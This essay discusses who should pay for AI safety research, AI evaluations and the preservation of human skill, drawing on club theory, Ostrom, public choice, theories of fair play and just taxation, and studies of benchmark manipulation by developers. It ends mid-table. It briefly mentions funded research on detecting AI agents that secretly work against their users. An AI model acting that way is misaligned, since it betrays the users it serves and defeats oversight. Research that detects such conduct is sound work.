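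The insurance available to AI companies is small compared with the possible losses. In October 2025, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI might have up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a disputed figure. A year later, Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

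### Clubs and lighthouses

Companies can also share the cost of something they all need. In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), James Buchanan asked how many people should share a good such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the fee for the others but adds to the crowding. The club is the best size when the saving from one more member just offsets the extra crowding.

A club that shares a secret AI test can become crowded, because each additional member makes the questions more likely to leak. Suppose the test costs $12 million a year, and each member adds $120,000 to every member's expected yearly losses from leaks. With five members, each pays $2.4 million in fees and expects to lose $600,000, for a total of $3 million. With ten members the total falls to $2.4 million, and with twenty it is back at $3 million. A club of ten is best for its members, and it needs no subsidy if the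 test is worth more than $2.4 million a year to each of them.

Club theory fits safety findings less well, because sharing them with more members causes no crowding that would limit the club's size, and the club cannot charge everyone the findings protect.

The most famous example in this debate is Coase's study of British lighthouses, "The Lighthouse in Economics" (1974). Coase reported that Trinity House, a seamen's guild with official duties, built no lighthouses in England between 1610 and 1675, while private investors built at least ten. In 1820, private owners ran 22 of the country's 46 lighthouses, and private investors had built 34 of the 46. Coase concluded that economists should stop using lighthouses as an argument for state provision.

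Later critics accepted most of these facts but questioned how private the system was. David Van Zandt argued in 1993 that the owners depended on the state to grant them the right to collect tolls, to set the rates and to make shipowners pay. In 2006 Elodie Bertrand added that the private system was inefficient. Defenders of private provision have since found a better example. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso described in 2018 how two entrepreneurs in the 1730s anchored a lightship in the Thames estuary and financed it by voluntary subscriptions, until Trinity House used its legal privileges against them.

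The lighthouses show that private investors can build and run a shared good, and may do it sooner than a public body. They are weaker evidence that people will pay for one voluntarily. Compulsory AI insurance would be similar, in that private companies would do the work and the law would make users contribute.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

The leading AI developers already have a club, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members have to show that they can build or deploy the most advanced models, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. In its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum reported operating revenue of about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next.

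Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work is a club good of the kind Buchanan described. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Each member gains from the others' warnings, and keeping the details inside the group makes attackers less likely to use them. The forum also publishes guidance on testing and on managing severe risks, which any developer can read for free.

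The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The Forum's four founding companies set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second, in November 2025.

One early grant helped the non-profit SecureBio create the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The test is available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models would assist an attack with bacteria. The second round of funding drew more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on detecting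 AI agents that secretly work against their users, on AI agents' hacking skills, and on how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools.

These shared goods are useful and exist without taxpayers' money. But the whole fund amounts to no more than 3% of what leading AI companies were estimated to spend on safety in 2025 alone. Philanthropists contributed part of it, but the annual report does not give the amount. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors, so they may be benefiting from research that other members paid for, though they joined the forum after the fund began. After two rounds, less than $3 million remained, which the forum planned to spend on narrow, urgent projects.

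Another weakness is that xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members of the forum in 2025. Where safety depends on the least careful developer, an agreement among six careful ones gives the public little protection. Trout thinks the forum could be the beginning of something like the nuclear industry's institute but has a very long way to go.

### Users who govern a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without exhausting them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, which anyone could check by counting the cows. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight design principles that such long-lived arrangements had in common.

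The table applies them to a benchmark, MLPerf, and to a profession, American medicine. MLCommons, a non-profit group of companies, universities and individuals, runs MLPerf, which tests how fast computers train and run AI models.

| Ostrom's principle | MLCommons | American medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries decide who may use the resource | Only results that follow the rules may carry the MLPerf name | Only licensed doctors may practise |
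| Rules fit local conditions | Each test has its own rules, and the group replaces old tests | Each speciality sets its own training, such as 850 major operations for a general surgeon |
| Those affected can help change the rules | Members write the rules in working groups | Doctors sit on licensing boards and training committees |
| Users, or people answerable to them, do the monitoring | Competitors review each other's results before publication | Boards investigate complaints, and an accrediting body reviews training programmes |
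| Penalties start small and grow | The group can ask for a correction, move a result to a looser category or withdraw it | Boards can reprimand, suspend or remove a doctor |
| Disputes are cheap and quick to settle | A committee of participants rules on objections | Boards hold hearings, which can be slow and costly |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | Trademark law protects the group's control of the name | State law creates the boards and punishes unlicensed practice |
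| Larger systems have several layers | Working groups answer to a board | Hospitals, speciality boards, state boards and national bodies share the work |

MLCommons does well on monitoring, which Ostrom considered essential. A chip maker has a motive to check a rival's results, and the rules give it the information to do so. Tests of AI systems' knowledge are harder to police because developers rarely publish their training data, so a competitor cannot easily tell whether the data included the test questions.

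A benchmark also affects many people besides those who run it. A hospital that relies on a safety score and the patients it treats are not represented in the working group. Ostrom's cases involved at most about 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on the resource and expected to stay, whereas AI developers may not expect to use the same benchmark next year.

Medicine satisfies most of the principles and shows how a profession can protect its skill commons. If trainee surgeons must perform 850 major operations, a hospital cannot give all the routine ones to a machine and still train surgeons. Most software engineers and financial analysts have no equivalent rule. But state law gives medicine's rules much of their force, and Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays hospitals billions of dollars a year toward training doctors. A self-governing profession can decide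 what training should include without raising the money for it. Milton Friedman also stressed the risk that a profession in control of entry will admit too few people in order to keep its fees high.

### Why governments might not do better

The gaps in private provision justify public money only if governments would spend it well. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared real markets with an ideal government instead of a real one. Public choice, a field Buchanan helped found, studies real governments by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. It gives several reasons to expect government failure.

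One problem is that officials lack information. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together in a way no planner could. A safety finding that is given away has no price that officials could use to judge its worth. Most people who understand the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them, so Trout expects a government agency to have as much trouble judging the risks as an insurer would.

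Public funding is also vulnerable to capture, in which an industry gains control of the public body that is supposed to oversee it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose ten companies split a $330 million research programme equally. Each gets $33 million, while the average American pays about $1. The companies will lobby hard to keep the programme even if it achieves nothing, and few taxpayers will find it worth their time to object. In AI, developers could steer grants toward research that improves their products, or support expensive compulsory tests that small rivals can't afford.

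Research that prevents an accident in ten years wins a government few votes, because nobody notices an accident that did not happen. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's plans. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A five-year research project is hard to staff if its funding may last only until the next election.

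These arguments are stronger against some kinds of public action than others. The information problem is most serious when a government tells companies exactly how to build a product. It matters less for grants, because the government can ask outside scientists to choose among proposals. Capture is at least as great a danger in private bodies. In 2025, everyone on the Frontier Model Forum's board worked for a member company. Private commitments can also be short-lived. OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to work on controlling future superhuman systems, and the institute that first managed the AI Safety Fund announced its closure less than two years after the fund began.

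Government failure therefore works like an extra cost, and public funding is justified only if a project's benefits still exceed its total cost. The hypothetical test of office AI systems returned $3 of benefit for each dollar spent. If a government wasted half the money, the test would still return $1.50, which justifies the spending if raising a dollar in taxes costs the public $1.30. With the same waste, a project that would otherwise return $2 would return only $1, so the public would do better to leave it to a club or do without it.

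## Whether people may fairly be made to pay

A project can be worth several times its cost and still leave some of the people who pay for it worse off. The invented test of office AI systems costs $10 million and is worth $1 million to each of thirty organisations. Suppose a government funds it with an equal tax on those thirty and on 300 others that have no use for it. Each pays about $30,000, so each of the thirty ends up about $970,000 better off and each of the others about $30,000 worse off.

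The project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that losers can take little comfort in money they never receive. A change passes the stricter Pareto test only if it leaves nobody worse off, and few public programmes do.

Calling something a public good doesn't settle whether the government may tax people for it. *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (Hume 2024) gives the example of a theocracy that broadcasts only religious services. The broadcasts are non-rival and non-excludable, but the government could defend them only by appealing to its religion.

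Even if everyone gains from a tax, forcing people to pay it needs a further moral argument. A stranger who washes your car without asking can't then take $20 from your wallet, even if a clean car is worth $30 to you. The philosopher David Schmidtz attributed the appeal of the public goods argument to how few moral assumptions it needs. But the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe thought it needs a large one, that people may use force against anyone who would benefit from a good and won't help pay for it.

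### Fair play and Nozick's loudspeakers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the best-known argument that people can owe something for benefits they never asked for. He wrote in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". On this view, villagers who stop watering their gardens in a drought can fairly complain about a neighbour who shares the saved water but leaves the sprinkler on. The philosopher John Rawls later called this obligation the duty of fair play. Garrett Cullity similarly argues in *Public goods and fairness* that when free riding is wrong, it is wrong because it is unfair.

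Robert Nozick attacked the principle in 1974 with a story about loudspeakers. Your neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day a year using it to broadcast music and entertaining talk. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but when your turn comes after 138 days, you would rather keep the day for yourself. Nozick thought you owe the neighbours nothing, because giving people a benefit doesn't entitle a group to demand something in return.

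By 1971 Rawls had also narrowed the principle of fair play to bind only people who had voluntarily accepted the benefits. Nobody can accept or refuse national defence in the ordinary sense, so this version does not cover the goods for which free riding is the greatest problem.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, answered that Nozick's examples all involve goods people can easily do without. Suppose instead that hostile neighbours threaten to massacre the inhabitants of a small territory, who respond with compulsory military service. A resident who stays at home is just as safe as the others and has done nothing to earn it. Klosko thinks this resident plainly has a duty to serve, although the scheme sprang up without their consent. In Klosko's view, people owe a share of the cost of a non-excludable good on three conditions:

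- They need it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. Physical security is the clearest case.
- It is obviously worth more to the community than it costs.
- The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

The scheme's supporters have to show that it meets these conditions. The person who never asked to join doesn't have to prove anything.

### Which of the three resources meets Klosko's test

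Safety research has the strongest claim to meet the first condition, because protection from a catastrophe that could kill billions is as basic as protection from an army. People who think the danger is imaginary are not automatically exempt from paying, because Klosko's test is whether people have strong, reasonable grounds to regard a good as necessary.

The condition about cost is harder to meet. Klosko discusses the island city of Melos, which resisted an Athenian force it had almost no chance of defeating, and concludes that no citizen had a duty to join the defence: "Hopeless causes require volunteers." A safety programme might also have only a slim chance of preventing a disaster. But the Melians risked their lives, whereas a programme costing $1 billion a year would take about $3 from each American, which may be worth paying for a slim chance. Its supporters still have to give some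 evidence that the research lowers the risk at all.

Only some evaluations qualify. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon serves physical security, but a ranking of chatbots for office work doesn't. The ranking's producer can also charge for it. Klosko thinks if a supplier can exclude people who don't pay, people owe a share of the cost only when they choose to use the good.

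A society also needs people who can treat patients and keep the electricity on when AI systems fail, so maintaining a modest reserve of human skill probably meets the test. Preserving every junior post in finance or software doesn't, because people could live acceptable lives with fewer human analysts and programmers.

Klosko argues that people who already owe support to a scheme that provides necessities must also pay for its optional goods, unless they can show that the scheme as a whole has become unfair or now costs them more than it gives them. He uses this to justify public spending on transport, parks and education, and it would seem to cover a public AI benchmark too.

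Klosko's argument may justify too much. Suppose the protection of the army and the courts is worth $5,000 a year more to a citizen than they pay in tax. Charging them another dollar for a useless benchmark would not cancel that gain, nor would charging a dollar each for a thousand other extras. By the same reasoning, a neighbourhood that ran both an army and Nozick's loudspeakers could charge everyone for the loudspeakers. The argument works better for extras that plainly benefit everybody, and Klosko is most confident of it in those cases.

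### Contracts and honest holdouts

In *The Limits of Government* (1991), Schmidtz looked for ways to fund public goods without force. One is the assurance contract, a promise to pay that binds people only if enough others make it too. Each of the thirty organisations could sign a contract to pay $333,000 for the office test if all thirty sign. An organisation that signed wouldn't risk paying for a test that never gets built. It also couldn't get the test free by refusing to sign, because one refusal would cancel the project.

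Klosko (1992) pointed out in *Review of The Limits of Government* that requiring everyone to sign also gives each organisation great bargaining power. The last to sign could demand a discount, knowing that the others would lose nearly $20 million if it refused. If the contract needed only twenty signatures, each signer would pay $500,000 and still be $500,000 ahead, but each organisation would hope to be one of the ten that pay nothing. A whole country could never collect everyone's signature, and one person's missing contribution would make no visible difference to the result.

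Libertarians answer that voluntary funding can be inefficient and still be good enough. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* points out that economic theory predicts an inefficient supply of defence without taxes, but doesn't show that the supply would be too small to defend a country. The same could be true of AI safety, though it is harder to tell that research on an unprecedented danger is insufficient than that an army is too small.

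Schmidtz was also concerned about "honest holdouts", people who refuse to pay because they really don't want the good at the price. A taxpayer might think that AI catastrophes are science fiction, or that safety research mainly helps companies build systems that nobody should build. A tax stops free riders by making everyone pay, including honest holdouts. Exempting the holdouts would be fairer, but free riders could then claim to be holdouts too, and tax collectors couldn't tell them apart.

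### Near-unanimity for optional spending

The left-wing Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that doesn't serve their interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). To prevent this, he proposed in *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958, first published in German in 1896) that parliament vote on each new item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. The package would need nearly unanimous support.

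Suppose a testing programme costs $12 million and is worth $14 million to one group of voters, $5 million to another and $1 million to a third. If each group paid $4 million, the third would lose $3 million and vote no. If the groups instead paid $8.4 million, $3 million and $0.6 million, all three would gain, and the proposal could pass. If no division of the cost left everyone better off, the programme would not be worth its cost to these voters.

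The method works only if people are honest about what the programme is worth to them. If the first group pretended to value it at $8 million, the group would pay about $6.9 million instead of $8.4 million under a tax proportional to the stated values. If all the groups understated the value enough, the programme would fail even though everyone wanted it.

A single vote could also block what nearly everyone wants, so Wicksell settled for large majorities such as three-quarters or seven-eighths. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, notes that sixteen American states now require more than a simple majority to raise taxes, including two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas. These rules apply only to the tax, whereas Wicksell wanted legislators to judge the tax and the spending together.

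Wicksell also thought that consent could make a tax just only if the existing distribution of wealth was just. A unanimity rule can't correct an unjust distribution, because the rich would veto any loss. Similarly, an AI developer that profits from a system that endangers other people could use the rule to veto any plan to make it pay for their protection. The rule therefore works better for funding optional goods than for stopping some people from harming others.

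Rawls borrowed the rule in 1971 for such optional goods. Pamuk (2018) explains in *Justifying Public Funding for Science* that Rawls separated spending that justice requires, which everyone must support, from spending that people merely want. An "exchange branch" of government would arrange the second kind and tax people only in proportion to their benefit. Rawls gave the arts and sciences as examples of this second kind.

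The philosopher Brian Barry thought an ordinary majority vote was enough to justify making people pay if the procedure was fair. I pay toward your football stadium and you pay toward my opera house, and over time we both get more of what we want. Rawls later accepted majority voting for such projects as well. The bargain is unfair to anyone who is always in the minority, and a person who objects to all AI spending might lose every vote on it.

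Pamuk argues that the case for funding some research differs from the case for funding opera and stadiums, because governments need facts to make good policy and citizens need expertise independent of the government to hold it to account. A state that has a duty to do something also has a duty to support the research it needs to do it. If a government uses AI to decide who gets disability payments, for example, it owes applicants a test of whether the system works. By this reasoning, the test is a cost of treating people justly and doesn't need every taxpayer's consent. The reasoning doesn't cover a test that helps companies choose office software.

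### Paying for skill because it is worth having

So far, the case for publicly funding human skill has rested only on how it protects people. Some people also value skill for its own sake, and would want children to learn to draw, argue or prove theorems even if AI did these better. A government that funded skill for this reason would seem to favour one view of the good life. Someone who is happy to leave proofs to a machine and spend the time fishing could ask why they should pay for it.

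The economist Richard Musgrave coined the term "merit goods" for goods that governments supply because they think people ought to have more of them than they would choose to buy. His examples included free school lunches and subsidised housing. A government might treat skill as a merit good if people underestimate how much they will miss it, as students who let AI write every essay may do. But this reason is paternalistic, and weaker for adults who know what they are giving up. Musgrave later gave a different reason for supplying such goods, which is that people may support things their community values, such as learning and the arts, even when they don't enjoy them personally.

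Joseph Raz argued more directly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments should help people live good lives, a position philosophers call perfectionism. For Raz, people run their own lives only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and many options depend on shared practices that nobody can create alone. You can't choose to be a surgeon in a society without surgery. Raz thought governments could often use honours and grants instead of commands, so nobody would have to become skilled. But the taxes that fund the grants would still be compulsory, and Raz justified them by a duty to give other people the conditions for an independent life.

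In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), Charles Taylor questioned whether benefits to individuals capture everything of value in a shared good. A dam is a public good whose value is the sum of its benefits to the households it protects from flooding. Taylor argued that a culture is different because the things people value in it make sense only against a background of shared understanding. A craft may be similar to a culture in this way. A joiner's pride in a good joint depends on other people who can tell a good joint from a bad one, and a list of the private benefits to each of them would not fully describe what would be lost if the craft disappeared.

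Rawls accepted that people tend to enjoy using complex abilities, but denied that this entitled a government to subsidise those abilities at other people's expense. He thought the value of universities or theatres in themselves did not justify public funding unless the people who pay receive compensating benefits. Rawls later allowed a majority to vote to fund skill for its own sake once society has met the demands of justice. Jonathan Quong disagrees and would apply neutrality to everyday spending too, so even a majority could not fund skill for that reason alone.

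Leaving skill to voluntary funding isn't perfectly neutral either. In *Public Good Fairness*, Patten argues that voluntary schemes can be biased against ideas of the good life that depend on collective action. Someone who wants to live in a society full of skilled people can't buy that alone, as they could a fishing rod. Patten concludes that fairness sometimes gives states good reason to fund optional goods that not everyone values.

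### Dworkin's middle way

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to justify public money for the arts without ranking people's ways of life. He thought no government should spend public money on the assumption that admiring a Titian is a better way to pass the time than watching football. His essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985) compares a culture to a language. People need a language before they can choose what to say in it, and a richer one lets them say more. A government can therefore protect the structure of the culture, including its range of forms and its capacity for innovation, and leave people to decide what to do with it. Later generations would benefit from having a wide choice, whatever they did with it.

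Much of this also applies to skill. When nobody practises a skill, learning it soon stops being a real choice, because beginners need teachers, and books can't convey everything a good teacher knows. Someone in 2060 who wants to diagnose patients without AI or design a bridge by hand could do so only if others had kept practising those skills.

Dworkin's argument supports preserving a wide range of skills more than a large number of skilled workers. A few good schools and enough practitioners to teach in them might keep a craft available, even if machines did nearly all the paid work. A government that followed Dworkin would spend first on skills close to disappearing, including ones with little economic value, and would have no reason to protect a popular profession that people will enter anyway. It would also have to count the options AI adds. A person who never learned to program can now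 make software with AI, so a rule that kept AI out of programming to protect old skills could leave people with less choice overall.

Several liberals think Dworkin's position isn't neutral, because someone who wants a simple life within one tradition may see little value in complexity and choice. Harry Brighouse objected that citizens will suspect favouritism whatever officials say. A list of protected skills would invite that suspicion, since a committee of professors might favour their own profession. Hume replies that people also suspect favouritism when a new road avoids the neighbourhoods of the rich, but few conclude that governments should stop building roads. A government can answer the suspicion by showing what shared benefit the money produces, and that it does so effectively compared with the alternatives.

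Quong objects that people can pay for libraries, galleries and operas at the door, so these are not real public goods. A trainee surgeon can likewise pay for training and will earn more because of it. Hume answers that train subsidies benefit passengers privately but also give everyone cleaner air, because fewer people drive. Subsidies for a surgeon's training can be defended in the same way if they also preserve the profession's ability to notice when AI makes mistakes. This defence depends on the wider benefit being real, and for some crafts that benefit may be very small.

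### What one generation owes the next

People who have not been born can't sign an assurance contract or veto a budget, so people alive today could unanimously approve a plan that saved money on training and left the next generation without experts.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed a "just savings" principle to protect later generations. Each generation should save at the rate it would want earlier generations to have followed, until society can support just institutions securely. After that, each generation only has to preserve what those institutions need. Rawls counted knowledge, techniques and skills as part of the capital to be saved, along with factories and machines.

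The principle gives much stronger reasons to preserve some skills than others. Courts need people who can judge expert evidence, and voters need someone independent who can check what officials and companies tell them. A generation that let those abilities disappear would pass on weaker institutions than it received. The principle gives no reason to preserve the ability to format a spreadsheet, because just institutions don't depend on it.

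Skill can't be saved like money, so each generation has to train the next. People who learned from senior colleagues without paying the full cost might owe similar help to beginners, much as fair play requires people who benefit from others' work to do their part. Nozick would probably answer that people owe nothing for teaching they never agreed to repay.

A generation might instead replace what it uses up. The economist Robert Solow argued that people owe their successors a general capacity to live well, rather than any particular resource. If reliable AI can do a job better than people, it may be a perfectly good substitute for the human skill. But later generations may need that skill to judge whether the AI they inherit is reliable, which is a reason to preserve at least a little of it.

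Schmidtz offered a different way to protect later generations. He argued that John Locke's requirement to leave "enough and as good" for others may oblige people to turn common resources into private property, because owners have a reason not to exhaust them. Klosko doubted that this settles how much each person may take. Private ownership also doesn't suit a profession, because an employer can't own its trainees as it can own a pasture, and may lose them to a competitor.

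Rawls also warned against asking too much of people alive today. If AI makes future people far richer, a heavy tax today would move money from poorer people to richer ones. This objection is stronger against taxes for general investment than against taxes for preventing a catastrophe, because people have to survive to benefit from the extra wealth.

### Three ways to divide one bill

People who agree that a programme deserves compulsory funding can still disagree about whether the money should come from those who benefit, those who cause the risk or those who can best afford to pay. Suppose a national programme of testing and safety research costs $120 million a year. In this invented example, AI developers receive 10% of the benefit, cause 80% of the risk and have 5% of the income. Companies that use AI receive 40% of the benefit, cause the other 20% of the risk and have 25% of the income.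 The richest tenth of households receive 10% of the benefit and have 40% of the income, and other households receive 40% of the benefit and have 30% of the income.

| Who pays | By benefit ($m) | By risk caused ($m) | By income ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 12 | 96 | 6 |
| Companies that use AI | 48 | 24 | 30 |
| Richest tenth of households | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Other households | 48 | 0 | 36 |

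Charging people according to how much they benefit is closest to Wicksell's idea of a tax as the price of a public service. It suits an evaluation that compares AI systems for office work, because users gain money from the results. It seems less fair for protection from a danger that other people created, because the potential victims would have to pay part of the cost. A catastrophe would threaten rich and poor alike, so if each life counts equally, everyone would owe about the same amount. At $1 billion a year, that is about $3 per American, too little for the division to matter much. At $50 billion it is about $150, which is 0.75% of a $20,000 income but 0.1% of a $150,000 income.

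Making those who cause the risk pay avoids charging the victims and gives developers a reason to reduce the danger. But somebody would have to estimate each developer's share of a risk that may never materialise. If the government charged by revenue, a careful developer with many customers might pay more than a reckless one with few. A levy could also miss a foreign company, or a group that gives its model away and earns nothing from it. Developers might also pass some of their share on to the companies that use AI. If they passed on half of their $96 million, those companies would pay $72 million in total and the developers $48 million. That may be reasonable, since those companies profit from the risky systems too.

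Charging by income means that the people who will miss the money least pay the most, and it works even when nobody can measure benefits or assign blame. It suits protection that everybody needs. Its weakness is that voters who pay little may approve programmes of little value, which was the problem Wicksell wanted to prevent. As Filoso describes it, Musgrave responded by dividing the budget. One part would correct the distribution of income with taxes based on ability to pay, and another would fund public services with taxes based on benefit.

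The three principles sometimes agree, as when a large, profitable accounting firm replaces its trainees with AI and then hires experienced auditors from firms that still train people. The large firm benefits from the shared pool of skill, helps to shrink it, and can afford to contribute. A small firm that keeps training juniors who later leave has a good claim to some of that contribution.

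## Whether privately funded tests and evaluators serve the public

How to share the cost of evaluation matters only if private funding leaves gaps worth paying to fill. AI companies already run many tests and publish the results for free, but this may not mean that the market works, because the results are hard to compare and outsiders often can't check them.

### What developers report

When a company releases a model, its announcement usually includes a table of benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that eleven leading developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. By its figures, only about 17 were used by six or more developers. Even the most popular, a set of problems from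 an American mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

A buyer comparing two models may therefore struggle to find many tests with results for both. Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench measures programming ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a programming test. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

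People in industry made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, academics 39.0%, and government employees 0.4%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%.

These figures fit Esposito and Zhang's prediction that the market will produce too many benchmarks that favour particular developers. They don't prove it, because some benchmarks measure abilities that only a few products have. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers report much of their safety testing. Independent testers can run an open benchmark on any model they can access, even if the developer's announcement doesn't mention it. The study shows that companies' announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, but it doesn't establish how well others provide the missing comparisons.

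Comparable scores would still be of limited use if the tests measured the wrong things. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a benchmark as an incentive, because developers put effort into whatever raises the score. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for a question is

v = w × x / (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of better performance on that kind of question, x measures how easily developers can improve on it, s is the random variation in the results, and r measures how much developers dislike risk. Suppose x is 4 and rs is 1 for two questions, one worth 1 to society and the other worth 0.2. They should get weights of 0.8 and 0.16. Most benchmarks average their questions equally, so a developer gains as much from improving on the second as on the first.

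Haupt and colleagues then compared the questions in several well-known benchmarks with a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted humans to stay involved. Only about 6% of the benchmarks' weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while more than a quarter fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI.

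Workers' wishes about what to automate are a narrow measure of the public interest. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would score poorly by that measure, since few workers want that task automated. The benchmarks in the study are also older multiple-choice tests, and the data on costs and random variation come from small models. Academics and a non-profit institute wrote most of these benchmarks, so their mismatch with workers' wishes is hard to attribute to commercial funding. A publicly funded test could have the same fault if nobody asked the public what to measure.

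### When developers influence the test

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. New questions arrive all the time, which makes memorising them less useful, and the voters are unpaid.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that the Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

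Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, while the score of a company that tests only one version will on average be right. Further votes would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of picking the version whose style Arena voters happen to prefer.

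Large companies also got more of the data that volunteers produced. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. To see whether more data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model with different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

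Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of these companies, and began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than others. The study's proposed remedies include publishing every score and limiting each company to testing three versions at once. These rules would cost very little, so the Arena's problems are a better argument for rules about access than for public funding.

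FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a stronger argument for public money. Its creator, the research organisation Epoch AI, approached several possible funders before making an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch holds back. Epoch can test any company's models, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

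Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a record FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch said in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

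Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could study exactly where its models failed, an advantage its competitors lacked. Holding back the solutions to 50 problems helps, but 50 problems are too few for a precise test. A model that can solve 40% of such problems would typically score about 7 percentage points above or below that on 50 of them, compared with about 3 points on all 300.

The benchmark might not exist without OpenAI's money, and Epoch itself published the terms after people complained. But a funder with no model of its own could have paid for the same problems without getting privileged access to them.

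### Open tests and held-out tests

Anyone can inspect an open test and find its faults. For example, researchers found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a customer-service test for AI agents. But open tests' questions also leak into training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none of ten recent ones.

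A held-out test stays useful longer, but outsiders can't check it for faulty questions and must trust whoever keeps it secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines the risks of relying on private companies to keep such tests. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on secret tests. Truong and colleagues point out that the data it sells may resemble its test questions. Its customers could then get higher scores without anyone intending to cheat.

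Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a test's content, including the questions, answers and exact scoring rules, stays secret but its design is public. The design includes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions test, already works roughly like this. Its owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

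NIST, the American standards agency, has tested face-recognition software in a similar way. It keeps its test images secret, accepts software from any company, and publishes error rates, including differences between demographic groups. This method is harder to use on the most powerful AI models because their developers don't want to hand them over. Testers usually have to send each question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it, so a held-out test also becomes less reliable with use.

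Some researchers reject the compromise. Advocates of full openness would rather keep adding new questions, because they think any secrecy favours insiders. Others would hide the design as well, since a developer that knows what a test measures can train for it. In several economic models that Truong and colleagues review, people who don't know exactly how an evaluator will score them put less effort into gaming the test, which gives some support to secrecy.

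The compromise also leaves open who should keep the questions secret. Publishing the design lets outsiders judge whether a test measures the right thing, but not whether its keeper has shown the questions to a favoured company. A public agency has less reason to do this because it has no models to sell, but a government that wants its own country's companies to win may still be tempted to help them.

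### What it costs to test an AI agent

Evaluation used to be cheap, since a chatbot only has to answer a list of questions once. Researchers have found that a small sample of the questions often ranks models almost as well as the full list, and in one case researchers cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200. AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, cost much more to test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the following figures, current in April 2026.

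| Test | What the agent has to do | Cost of one full run |
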